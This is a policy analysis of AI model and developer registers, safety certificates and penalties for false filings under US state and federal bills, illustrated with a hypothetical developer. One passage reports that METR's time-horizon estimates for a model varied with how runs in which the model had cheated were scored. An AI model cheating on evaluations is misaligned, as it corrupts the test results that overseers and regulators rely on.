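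The register also seems to be a poor record of how models change. The November notice mentions only one service whose filed information changed in September and October. Developers update chatbots far more often than that, so either most updates don't count as changes or companies aren't reporting them.

### Received or judged?

A reader who finds Heron on the EU's list could conclude that it passed a computing threshold or that the Commission designated it. If Brackwater had argued for an exemption, the reader could also conclude that the Commission had rejected the argument. The listing is closer to a warning than to a finding that Heron is safe, since the list names the models that the EU considers capable of large-scale harm.

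A Chinese filing number probably shows that officials looked at the service and were satisfied with it. The best evidence is how long filing takes. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If officials only stamped forms, filing wouldn't take two months and companies wouldn't need such guidance.

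For a public chatbot in China, the filing is close to a licence, even though its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Enforcement in 2025 fits this reading. A national campaign targeted AI products that had not been filed, and officials in Shanghai had 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, remove unfiled products and their advertising. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* found that local penalties that year mostly concerned content safety and filing.

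Officials can approve a service on grounds that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Chinese rules require providers to respect "core socialist values" and keep prohibited content out of their answers, and Convergence Analysis concluded that the register was mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. The technology site Yesky reported in *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* that the filings had confirmed the technical safety and content compliance of the seven phone services. In its November notice, the regulator reported that the listed services had completed the filing, but did not claim that this confirmed their safety or compliance. A user who looks up a chatbot's filing number won't learn from it whether anyone tested if the model would help with biological weapons.

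## What new registers have been proposed?

The first proposals for a national AI register, in 2023 and 2024, would have listed models and described what they could do. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, would list companies without requiring any information about their models. A Senate bill from the same week would list models, as the first proposals would have, but with a different test for which ones to include.

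### The early proposals

In July 2023, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). The commentary argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and called for confidential national registers of models around or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself.

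Under the proposal, governments would also make it unlawful for anyone, including customers, to deploy or use an unregistered model, so a bank buying a chatbot service could ask the supplier for proof of registration. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act put no such duty on customers. The proposed duty would be a cheap way to find unregistered models, because every careful buyer would check for registration.

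The ban on use would give registration much of the force of a licence. A company that made an inadequate or deceptive disclosure would at least lose its registration, and then nobody could lawfully use its model. But the register, like New York's, would set no safety standard. Hadfield and colleagues saw registration as a first step that would give officials some expertise, and licences would follow if legislators saw a need.

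They expected most of the companies that complied to be harmless, but thought the requirement would help because a company avoiding something so simple would stand out and attract the attention of law enforcement. This works if the company sells its model, because a customer may ask about registration, but much less well if the company keeps the model for its own staff.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that the state laws later used. The reports were to cover matters such as who held a model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a shift in the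 politics, from OpenAI openly arguing for licensing powerful models in 2023 to the federal government opposing states' attempts to regulate them. A new president can revoke a reporting duty created by executive order, which is a good reason to put one in a statute.

McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the Carnegie idea into a fuller design in 2024, in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. They proposed a central database of standard commercial information and safety information about frontier models and the companies deploying them. Developers would have to supply this information before public deployment. It would include test methods and results, whereas the Carnegie proposal asked for known capabilities but no evidence of them.

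### The FRONTIER Act follows New York's form

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill was still in committee in early September and will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill copies New York's disclosure statement almost clause by clause. It would likewise ban developers from operating without a current statement and require them to list the same owners and contacts. The main difference in content is that developers would list every U.S. office, not only those in New York.

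New York decides whether a developer is large by looking at the previous calendar year. Under the federal bill, a developer would instead look back over 36 months on the first day of each month, and would have 90 days to register after first qualifying. If a laboratory already had enough revenue and its spending on AI development passed $1 billion in June 2028, it would become large on 1 July and have to register by 29 September, provided the act was at least a year old by then. A company whose revenue passed New York's threshold in the same month would not count as large there until January 2029.

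A developer would renew its statement every year instead of every two years. The same events as in New York would trigger an earlier renewal, and the new statement would be due by the date of the change. If a funding round gave Brackwater a new 5% owner on a Tuesday, the company would have to file by the end of that day.

The federal bill omits a phrase in New York's text that might let DIGIT add questions about models or safety. This small omission may matter more than any of the other differences. The Under Secretary could prescribe the form and manner of the statement, but the bill lists what the statement must identify. A federal official who wanted Brackwater to add Heron's test results would therefore have a weaker legal argument than a New York official would. The bill collects safety information through other documents, and its register would probably remain a list of companies.

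The Under Secretary would have to publish a list of the developers that had filed, without their contact information. As in New York, the text is somewhat unclear about whether the public would also see the developers' owners. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the list a "public registry of filed developers", which suggests a list of names.

### The office has no budget of its own

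The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but provides no money for the office. This official would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to write three sets of rules and set up channels for confidential reports. The office would then have to review every incident report from a developer, license the outside verifiers and keep the register.

The federal bill requires fees from large developers, but only enough to cover the cost of registration, while New York charges them for administering its whole act. The federal bill also has no clause letting the office keep the fees, and without one, federal agencies normally have to pay what they collect into the Treasury.

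Congress could easily fix this problem with a separate spending bill, which is how it usually funds agencies. But if the money came late, the Under Secretary would have to meet the first deadlines with staff borrowed from elsewhere in the department. An underfunded office could keep a good register of company names and still lack the specialists to read safety reports.

### Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them

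The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision.

Raising the thresholds would often make sense, because inflation makes $1 billion of spending less remarkable each year. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will also pass 10^26 operations, including some whose models are behind the frontier and pose little danger. Under a rule against lowering the thresholds, small companies can also be sure that an official can't bring them under the law without a vote in Congress.

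Better training methods, however, could make the computing threshold too high. If a developer could build a model as capable as Heron with 4 × 10^25 operations in 2029, that model would be as dangerous as Heron, but the bill would not cover it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take such gains in efficiency into account and to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. But it only allows the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds, so an official who concluded that the computing threshold was too high could only publish that conclusion. States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would pre-empt much of their law on the subject.

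Congress could deal with most of this by letting the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it, but not below a set minimum of, say, 10^25 operations, the current EU figure. It could keep the spending test to protect small companies.

### Senator Warner's register of models

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), S.5061, on 21 July 2026, two days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a register of frontier models. A provider would have to register each model before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. Brackwater would register Heron before releasing it and register Heron's successor separately.

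The bill had no co-sponsors in August, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation (*Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm King & Spalding judged it unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends (*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026).

Warner's definition of a frontier model covers any model, or combination of models, that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety, or that someone could modify to perform that way. The definition has no computing or revenue threshold, so a ten-person company that turned a freely available model into an expert hacking tool would probably have to register. The same company would not have to register under the FRONTIER Act because it is too small.

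The drawback is that a company can't tell from its accounts whether the definition applies, because that depends on testing the model and deciding what counts as high performance. The bill would create an AI Risk Board to develop the tests, with members from several agencies and outside experts, some affiliated with AI companies. NIST would have to set up the register within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the board would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting and no deadline for finishing the tests. For at least some months, companies would have to decide for themselves whether they were covered. NIST would also have to create a procedure for providers to contest the need to register a model, and they would probably use it often.

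The bill places the duties on a "provider" but does not define the word. If Brackwater trains Heron and a cloud company sells access to it, either or both might have to register it.

Besides registering, the provider would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The White House already has a voluntary arrangement for such access under a June 2026 executive order, and Warner would make it compulsory. The NSA could recommend changes, but the provider could release the model without making them. King & Spalding calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

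The register could also record one safety-related statement. NIST would have to write rules for a provider to attest that it had submitted the model to the NSA's test-bed, a secure environment for testing new models before release. The attestation would cover only submission, so Brackwater could truthfully make it about Heron even if the tests had gone badly, and a customer who saw it in the register could easily think Heron had passed.

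Two gaps in the bill weaken the register. The bill sets a fine of at least $100,000 a day for failing to give the NSA access, but it sets no amount for failing to register. A company that hid a model from the register would probably hide it from the NSA too, so the fine might still apply. The bill also does not say who may read the register. King & Spalding describes it as public, but the U.S. Senate text calls only for a register of models "that are available to the public" and does not require NIST to publish it.

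### Foreign developers and automated research

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much broader discussion draft in March 2026, the stage before a senator formally introduces a bill. The draft, whose name abbreviates to TRUMP AMERICA AI, has 17 titles on subjects from chatbots to copyright. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it would require foreign AI developers to register.

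The U.S. Senate's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* draft places this duty in a title on legal liability for AI products, in a subtitle with sections on "foreign agent registration", enforcement and a public registry. This placement suggests that the duty is mainly meant to help people sue. Someone harmed by a Shenzhen company's chatbot needs a defendant whom an American court can reach, and a registered agent in the United States could accept the legal papers. Such a register could be useful without holding any safety information. It would leave out Brackwater and every other American laboratory.

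Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, has proposed quarterly filings on automated AI research, in which AI systems do part of the work of developing new ones. These filings would report on an activity inside a company, so they form a separate category from lists of developers or models. They would also cover the share of a company's research that AI now does. New York and the FRONTIER Act call for quarterly summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries can leave out that share.

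That share is hard to define. If Heron writes a training program and an engineer spends ten minutes approving it, Brackwater could count the work as automated or as supervised by a person. Two companies with the same practices could therefore file very different numbers. Regulators would need a common definition to compare companies, but a company using its own definition would still reveal a trend if it calculated the figure the same way each quarter.

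### A laboratory with money but no customers

The hardest case for these registers is a laboratory with wealthy investors and almost nothing to sell. Suppose Tarn Research, an invented American company that no larger business controls, has spent $3 billion on AI development over three years and earned $20 million in total revenue. It has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and so far only its own staff use the model.

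| Register | What it would list | Would Tarn have to register? |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Models, with confidential descriptions of their capabilities | Yes, if the model passes the size and capability threshold |
| McKernon and colleagues | Models, with test methods and results | Yes, before public deployment |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | No |
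| Warner's bill | Models, with a possible attestation of submission for testing | Yes, before release, if the model meets the capability test |
| Blackburn's draft | Foreign developers | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Automated research inside companies | Depends on which companies must file |

Tarn would appear on neither of the two registers that list large developers, even though it has spent three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold. To count as a large developer under the bill, a company must also have revenue of more than $50 million, which Tarn does not. It would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish a transparency report when it released a model and report critical safety incidents. But the Under Secretary would have no contact person on file and might not know that the company had trained a frontier model.

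An earlier House draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is $50 million in total over three years, so a laboratory that spends enough on AI would qualify with average revenue of about $17 million a year. As in New York, a parent company's sales count too, but money from an investor that doesn't control the laboratory does not.

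The revenue condition makes some sense for the bill's heavier duties. Large developers must also pay for a yearly audit and maintain a safety framework, and legislators may have wanted to spare young companies and research bodies that work. But a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can easily fill in a form with its address, owners and contacts, so the condition makes little sense for registration. Congress could require every frontier developer to register and keep the revenue test for the other duties. Tarn would then have to register as soon as it began training a frontier model, because the bill defines anyone who has started such a training run as a frontier developer.

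Listing Tarn's model is harder because Warner's bill and the 2024 design both apply only once a developer offers a model to the public, and Tarn could use its model internally for years. The revoked executive order would have covered the model during training because its requirement was based on computing power. A model register could do the same by requiring an entry when training starts, although the developer would know little at that point about what the model could do. Tarn could enter the amount of computing power and the date at the start, then add its test results when it had them.

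## Who should sign a safety certificate, and what can it truthfully say?

A company can join the New York register, or the one in the FRONTIER Act, without anyone signing a statement about the safety of its models. A legislature that wanted such a statement would have to decide who signs it and what the signature covers. A certificate for Heron could contain any of three different claims, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

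| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| Brackwater followed its framework | The framework, test logs, internal records, interviews with staff | The company, or an outsider with full access |
| The framework is adequate | Proof that the tests detect dangerous abilities and the safeguards hold up, and a standard for how much risk is acceptable | Specialists with full access, who may still disagree |
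| Heron is acceptably safe | All of the above, plus knowledge of how people will use and modify Heron and of abilities that no test has found | Nobody, with confidence, before release |

An outsider can check the first claim only if the framework is specific. If Brackwater promised "appropriate testing", almost any test would keep that promise. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, tried to prevent this. It required developers to write their safety protocols in enough objective detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. A promise that five outside biologists would spend 200 hours trying to get weapons advice from Heron would meet this requirement.

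Adequacy is harder to judge. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two tasks to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but judging whether the argument is sound takes work.

Whoever judges adequacy also needs a standard. The one in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is surprisingly broad. It treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose Heron would bring $20 billion in benefits and carried a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected loss would be $5 billion, so on a simple reading Heron would pass. An expert on biological weapons might be able to estimate the 1%, but has no special knowledge of the $20 billion. The standard also applies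 the same way whether or not the people who get the benefits are the ones who bear the risk.

The third claim goes beyond what testing can establish. If Brackwater's testers find no dangerous ability, they have learned only that their methods didn't reveal one. Heron's users will spend far more hours with it than the testers did, and some will try things the testers never thought of. An honest signatory could describe the search and perhaps estimate the remaining risk, but could not certify that Heron has no undiscovered dangerous abilities.

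A true compliance certificate is weak evidence that a model is safe. Brackwater could fully comply with a poor framework and still release a dangerous model. It could also skip a test it had promised to run and release a model that turns out to be harmless.

### A company officer

SB 1047 contained the most developed plan for an officer's signature. It would have required the developer of a covered model to send California's attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's release or first use beyond training and testing, with another due every year while the model remained in use.

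The officer could not simply sign a sentence saying that the company had obeyed the law. The statement had to include:

- an assessment of the "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, that the model might reasonably cause or enable;
- an assessment of the risk that following the company's protocol would not be enough to prevent them;
- a description of how the officer had checked compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests behind the statement and contact details for any outside party the company had relied on.

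The second item would have required the officer to describe the weaknesses of the company's safety plan. The third matters because a chief technology officer can't know most of the facts firsthand. Brackwater's officer would depend on a testing team, which might depend on contractors. If the officer had read only a two-page summary, he or she would have had to disclose that in the statement.

The officer would have certified compliance with a section that banned release if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. By signing, the officer would therefore have claimed that the model was acceptably safe, at least in the sense that its risks were reasonable. Under a law that only required Brackwater to follow its own framework, the officer would be certifying only that the company had done so.

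An earlier draft of SB 1047 required the certification under penalty of perjury, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site. The final bill required only a signed statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway, and California enacted the narrower SB 53 a year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* calls for a weaker certificate. A company would name the officer mainly responsible for its safety framework, confirm before each deployment that it had implemented the framework, and certify its compliance on a public website. The proposal would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance and give companies 30 days to correct a violation. It doesn't require the named officer to sign the certificate, and it omits SB 1047's question of whether following the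 framework would be enough.

A public certificate has one advantage over a statement sent to an attorney general because employees can read it. An engineer who knows that Brackwater dropped a test can see that the company claimed to have run it.

Officers are well placed to know what the company did because they can question anyone in it and see results that never reached a report. But they also usually want the model to ship. These facts support having an officer certify what the company did and someone else judge whether it was sufficient.

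### An outside auditor

The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditor would answer the narrow question of whether the developer "substantially" complied with its framework. Suppose Brackwater promised 200 hours of testing by biologists and delivered 170. The auditor would have to decide whether the shortfall was material and, if so, describe it and the company's reasons for it. The signed report would also cover the company's internal controls, the audit's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

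The auditor would see unredacted records, but Brackwater could require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to defend a finding later. Brackwater would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with the law itself, including the duty to take reasonable care, so a company could not have made the audit easier by writing a lax protocol. The audits in the FRONTIER Act and in Illinois only check whether a company follows its own commitments.

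### A licensed verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would also need an IVO, the licensed body that judges adequacy. It would report at least every six months. Its lead officer would sign to certify four points:

1. The report is accurate and omits no material information.
2. The IVO was qualified to do the assessment.
3. It had no conflicts of interest.
4. The assessment followed the federal rules.

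None of these is a direct statement that the framework is adequate or the model safe. The body of the report contains the judgement on adequacy, and the officer vouches for the report's accuracy. A lawyer could argue that honestly reporting a mistaken judgement would not make the certificate false.

The bill would require a more direct signed opinion afterwards. Suppose an IVO sends a very large developer its report on 1 March 2028. The developer has until 15 March to describe how it has responded or will respond to the recommendations. If it replies that day, the IVO has until 22 March to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate "to ensure acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The developer must forward that opinion, with a summary of the findings, to the Under Secretary by 31 March.

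This opinion is the closest thing in the bill to a certificate of adequacy. But it can rest on actions the company only "intends to take", so the IVO may be judging a plan. The bill expressly penalises a developer for failing to send its response, but not for failing to carry out the recommendations. Later regulations might require developers to carry them out.

Under the bill, an IVO that decides an earlier finding of acceptable mitigation is no longer valid has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. A yearly officer's certificate has no such mechanism for withdrawing an outdated conclusion, even though a model's known abilities can change considerably in a year as users discover new ways to prompt it.

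An IVO would sign a claim about adequacy, but its licence would depend on the stronger claim about safety. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to look for problems early. It could also encourage them to make long lists of recommendations so that at least one covers whatever goes wrong.

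It is uncertain whether qualified verifiers will exist. King expects the bill to attract former AI company engineers, people from insurance and experts from government AI safety institutes, who would compete on reputation. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no independent private market for verification exists yet and that government must do the work at first. ARI's plan would avoid rushed licensing, but the government would need the same scarce specialists.

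### A certifier who brings legal protection

Developers have little reason to volunteer for a demanding certificate unless they get something for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed protecting them from lawsuits in return.

Under his plan, a government commission would license several competing private certifiers. Each would publish technical standards for safety and security, and developers could choose one and be audited yearly. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims, which are civil suits over injury or damage, when someone else misused its model. If Brackwater were certified and a criminal used Heron to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, the patients could not sue Brackwater. They could still sue if Brackwater had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the company's own use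 of Heron.

Ball argues that AI resembles electricity or the telephone network, whose providers mostly aren't liable for their customers' crimes, and that judges and juries are poorly placed to write safety standards one case at a time. He also offers weaker versions of the immunity. It could stop at, say, $500 million in property damage, or certification could create only a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could try to overturn.

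Ball's certificate would mean that the developer met an outside standard. That is stronger than compliance with the developer's own framework, because the developer doesn't write the standard. But developers would choose who applies it, and they might all choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, all its clients would lose immunity, including those that had done nothing wrong.

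Revocation would work best with many certifiers of similar size. There are only a few frontier developers, and if most of them used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct, but a commission might hesitate to use it even then.

ARI argues that compliance with a federal regime should create no immunity or presumption against liability. ARI and supporters of immunity disagree partly about how much a certificate can prove. Immunity rewards care if certifiers can reliably tell careful developers from careless ones, but otherwise it removes one of the existing incentives for care.

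### California registers the certifiers

California considered a scheme much like Ball's and then enacted something more modest. According to the law firm Pillsbury, SB 813 as first introduced would have had the attorney general designate private bodies whose certification gave developers an affirmative defence in some lawsuits. A 2026 version, according to a California State Assembly analysis, proposed a state commission that would write minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards for safety well beyond what that law requires.

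Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains neither the legal defence nor the commission. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating AI auditors as IVOs. An auditor will qualify by showing expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and the agency must consider the auditor's staff, methods and independence. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

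These IVOs share a name with the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act but have a different role. No developer in California has to hire one. Designation is a finding about the auditor, and under the statute it is not a state endorsement of any AI system or model. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Brackwater could show a jury an audit with favorable findings about Heron, and an injured person could presumably introduce one with unfavorable findings.

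A companion law that Newsom signed the same day creates a register of auditors. The agency must set up the register by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as an audit of internal controls needed to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an audit of Brackwater's compliance with its framework would probably count.

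Each auditor will have a registration number and must display it in advertising. Anyone can report misconduct, and an auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general. Every audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law in conducting the audit. The signature certifies only how the audit was done, so an auditor could truthfully sign a report that found Brackwater's testing very poor.

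The legislature seems to have relaxed a rule on auditor independence. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, and a general ban on interests that would impair the auditor's independence.

The new register will help customers check whether an auditor is genuine, but it won't show whether Brackwater has had an audit or what the auditor found. For now, California's rules mostly cover who may carry out audits, with much less on what auditors must check for. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the trade publication CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called the two laws a small step towards one.

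### Companies can rewrite the framework

A compliance certificate depends on a document that the developer can change. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Compliance certificates from before and after the change could both have been true, although the company had promised different things. ARI claims that all three top developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises they made in the past two years, but it doesn't list the cases.

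Developers have good reasons to revise a framework. Tests become obsolete, and a company that could never relax a promise would make fewer promises. A rule against changes would therefore penalize the developers with the most ambitious frameworks.

The FRONTIER Act allows a developer to change its framework and requires it to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Brackwater could weaken its biological-weapons threshold on 1 March, release Heron on 9 March and explain the change on 31 March. The company would have complied with the framework in force on release day, and an auditor would have to confirm that. The Under Secretary would write federal minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how much Brackwater could weaken its own.

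A certificate can deal with much of this by naming the framework version and listing the changes since the last one. Readers would then see the weaker promise beside the claim to have kept it. Deciding whether the change was acceptable requires a judgement on adequacy, which is the best reason to want an IVO as well as an auditor.

Ball notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, so he would certify the company rather than the model. A certificate for "Heron" that doesn't identify the version could soon describe a model that nobody uses.

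### One test can give several answers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

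The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Suppose Brackwater's framework required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, and tests of Heron gave the same three estimates. Brackwater could use either of the lower estimates to certify truthfully that Heron was below the threshold, while a rival could use the highest to claim the opposite, also truthfully.

Signatories can argue that a certificate may state its method and limits. METR's three figures are informative because METR explained the scoring. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe its scope, materials, methods and any limits on its ability to assess the framework. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

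This reply addresses deception but doesn't settle which figure should count. A company that describes its scoring rule honestly may still have picked it after seeing the results. The framework should therefore set the rule before testing starts. If other reasonable rules would put the model on the other side of a threshold, the certificate should include the results under those rules too.

### Two certificates for Heron

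Brackwater's marketing department might draft this:

> Brackwater AI has rigorously tested Heron in line with industry best practice. We certify that Heron is safe and poses no catastrophic risk.

No evidence could support the second sentence, and the first is too vague to be wrong. The chief technology officer could sign this instead:

> Brackwater tested the version of Heron released on 9 March 2027 between 11 January and 19 February 2027, running all six biological-weapons tests that version 2.1 of its framework requires. In the main test, 60 people without laboratory training wrote plans for growing a harmless bacterium, half of them with Heron and half with only a search engine. The Heron group scored 4 points higher out of 100 (95% confidence interval: −3 to 11). The framework's limit is 15 points, up from 10 in version 2.0. The tests did not cover trained biologists, retrained copies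 of Heron or projects longer than two weeks. I read the full report and interviewed the head of testing, but did not repeat any test. This certificate expires on 9 September 2027, or earlier if Brackwater changes Heron's weights.

A former employee who knew that the company had run only five tests could now prove the certificate false. A statistician would notice that the top of the confidence interval, 11 points, is over the old limit but under the new one, and would ask why Brackwater raised the limit.

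The officer can honestly sign every sentence, and nobody has to sign a claim that Heron is safe. A compliance auditor could confirm that the six tests took place and the scores are right, and an IVO could judge whether 15 points is a sensible limit.

The detailed certificate also gives Brackwater many more ways to be caught in an error, so a company free to choose would probably sign the vague one. A legislature that wants the detailed one would have to prescribe its contents, as California's legislature did for the officer's statement in SB 1047.

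## What is the penalty for a false filing?

California, New York and Illinois can each fine a large developer up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois can fine it up to $3 million for each later violation. All three states make an exception for statements that were honest and reasonable. False entries in a register fall under separate rules, which impose a daily fine and have no such exception.

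The federal FRONTIER Act would allow higher penalties but cover fewer statements. It would punish a false transparency report only if the developer knew it was inaccurate.

### The rules compared

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The word "materially" limits the ban to falsehoods that matter, so a typing error in a footnote probably wouldn't count.

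California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $10 million. Amendments lowered that maximum and added the good-faith defence, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York and Illinois have nearly the same ban. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also creates a register of large developers, like New York's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the Illinois penalties mimic those in New York's RAISE Act.

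The table compares the state laws with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026).

| Rule | Statements covered | State of mind | Defence | Penalty | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, safety | Catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also compliance with the framework | None specified | Honest and reasonable | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
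| New York and Illinois, safety | Same as California | None specified | Honest and reasonable | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, transparency report | Any subject the report must cover | Knowing | Honest and reasonable | Up to $1 million per violation, and per day if it continues | U.S. Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
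| FRONTIER Act, post-assessment report | A very large developer's response to its IVO | None specified | None | Up to $1 million per violation, and per day if it continues | Same as above |
| New York and Illinois, register | The disclosure statement | None specified | None | $1,000 a day, plus any other penalty | The state office, after a hearing |
| FRONTIER Act, register | The disclosure statement | None specified | None | $10,000 a day | U.S. Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |

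The state bans apply to statements a developer makes in any setting. If Brackwater's chief executive told a conference that Heron had passed six biological-weapons tests when it had passed four, New York's attorney general could sue. The FRONTIER Act's rule wouldn't apply, because it covers only transparency reports.

The federal bill would probably displace the state bans too. It would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers over disclosures about catastrophic risk, but general fraud laws would still apply. Brackwater might then face no penalty for a careless claim at a conference that could cost it $1 million under New York's act.

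The state penalties apply only to large developers. New York's act prohibits Tarn Research, the hypothetical laboratory with $3 billion in spending and almost no revenue, from lying about catastrophic risk, but sets no penalty if it does. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this because its penalty for a false transparency report applies to every frontier developer.

The bill is strictest about the post-assessment report, which a very large developer sends to the Under Secretary after each IVO assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report would be punishable even if the developer believed the report was correct. The rule for developers omits the word "knowingly", which appears in the rule for IVOs, so a court would probably conclude that Congress left it out on purpose.

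For IVOs, the bill bans knowing misrepresentations but sets no fine. A dishonest IVO could lose its licence and might face a court order.

### Honest mistakes, carelessness and lies

Under strict liability, a false statement is enough for a penalty. Under fault-based liability, an enforcer can punish the statement only if the developer was careless, or only if it knew the truth, depending on the law. Here are three ways Brackwater's transparency report could be wrong:

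- **New discovery.** The report claims that Heron gives no expert-level help with biological weapons, and every test supports this. Five months later a researcher finds a way of prompting Heron that gets such help.
- **Unread email.** The report claims that Brackwater ran six tests. The testing team had told the responsible officer by email that it ran only five, but the officer never opened the message.
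- **Lie.** The officer read the email and published the false number anyway.

| Case | Strict liability | New York's rule | FRONTIER Act's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New discovery | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Unread email | Penalty | Probably a penalty | Uncertain |
| Lie | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

New York's rule excuses only statements that were both honest and reasonable. The officer in the second case was honest, but publishing a number without checking it seems unreasonable.

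Whether Brackwater would be penalized under the FRONTIER Act depends on whose knowledge counts. The testing team knew the truth, and a court might treat an employee's knowledge as the company's. If the court considered only what the officer knew, Brackwater would avoid the penalty, and other companies would have an incentive to keep their officers uninformed.

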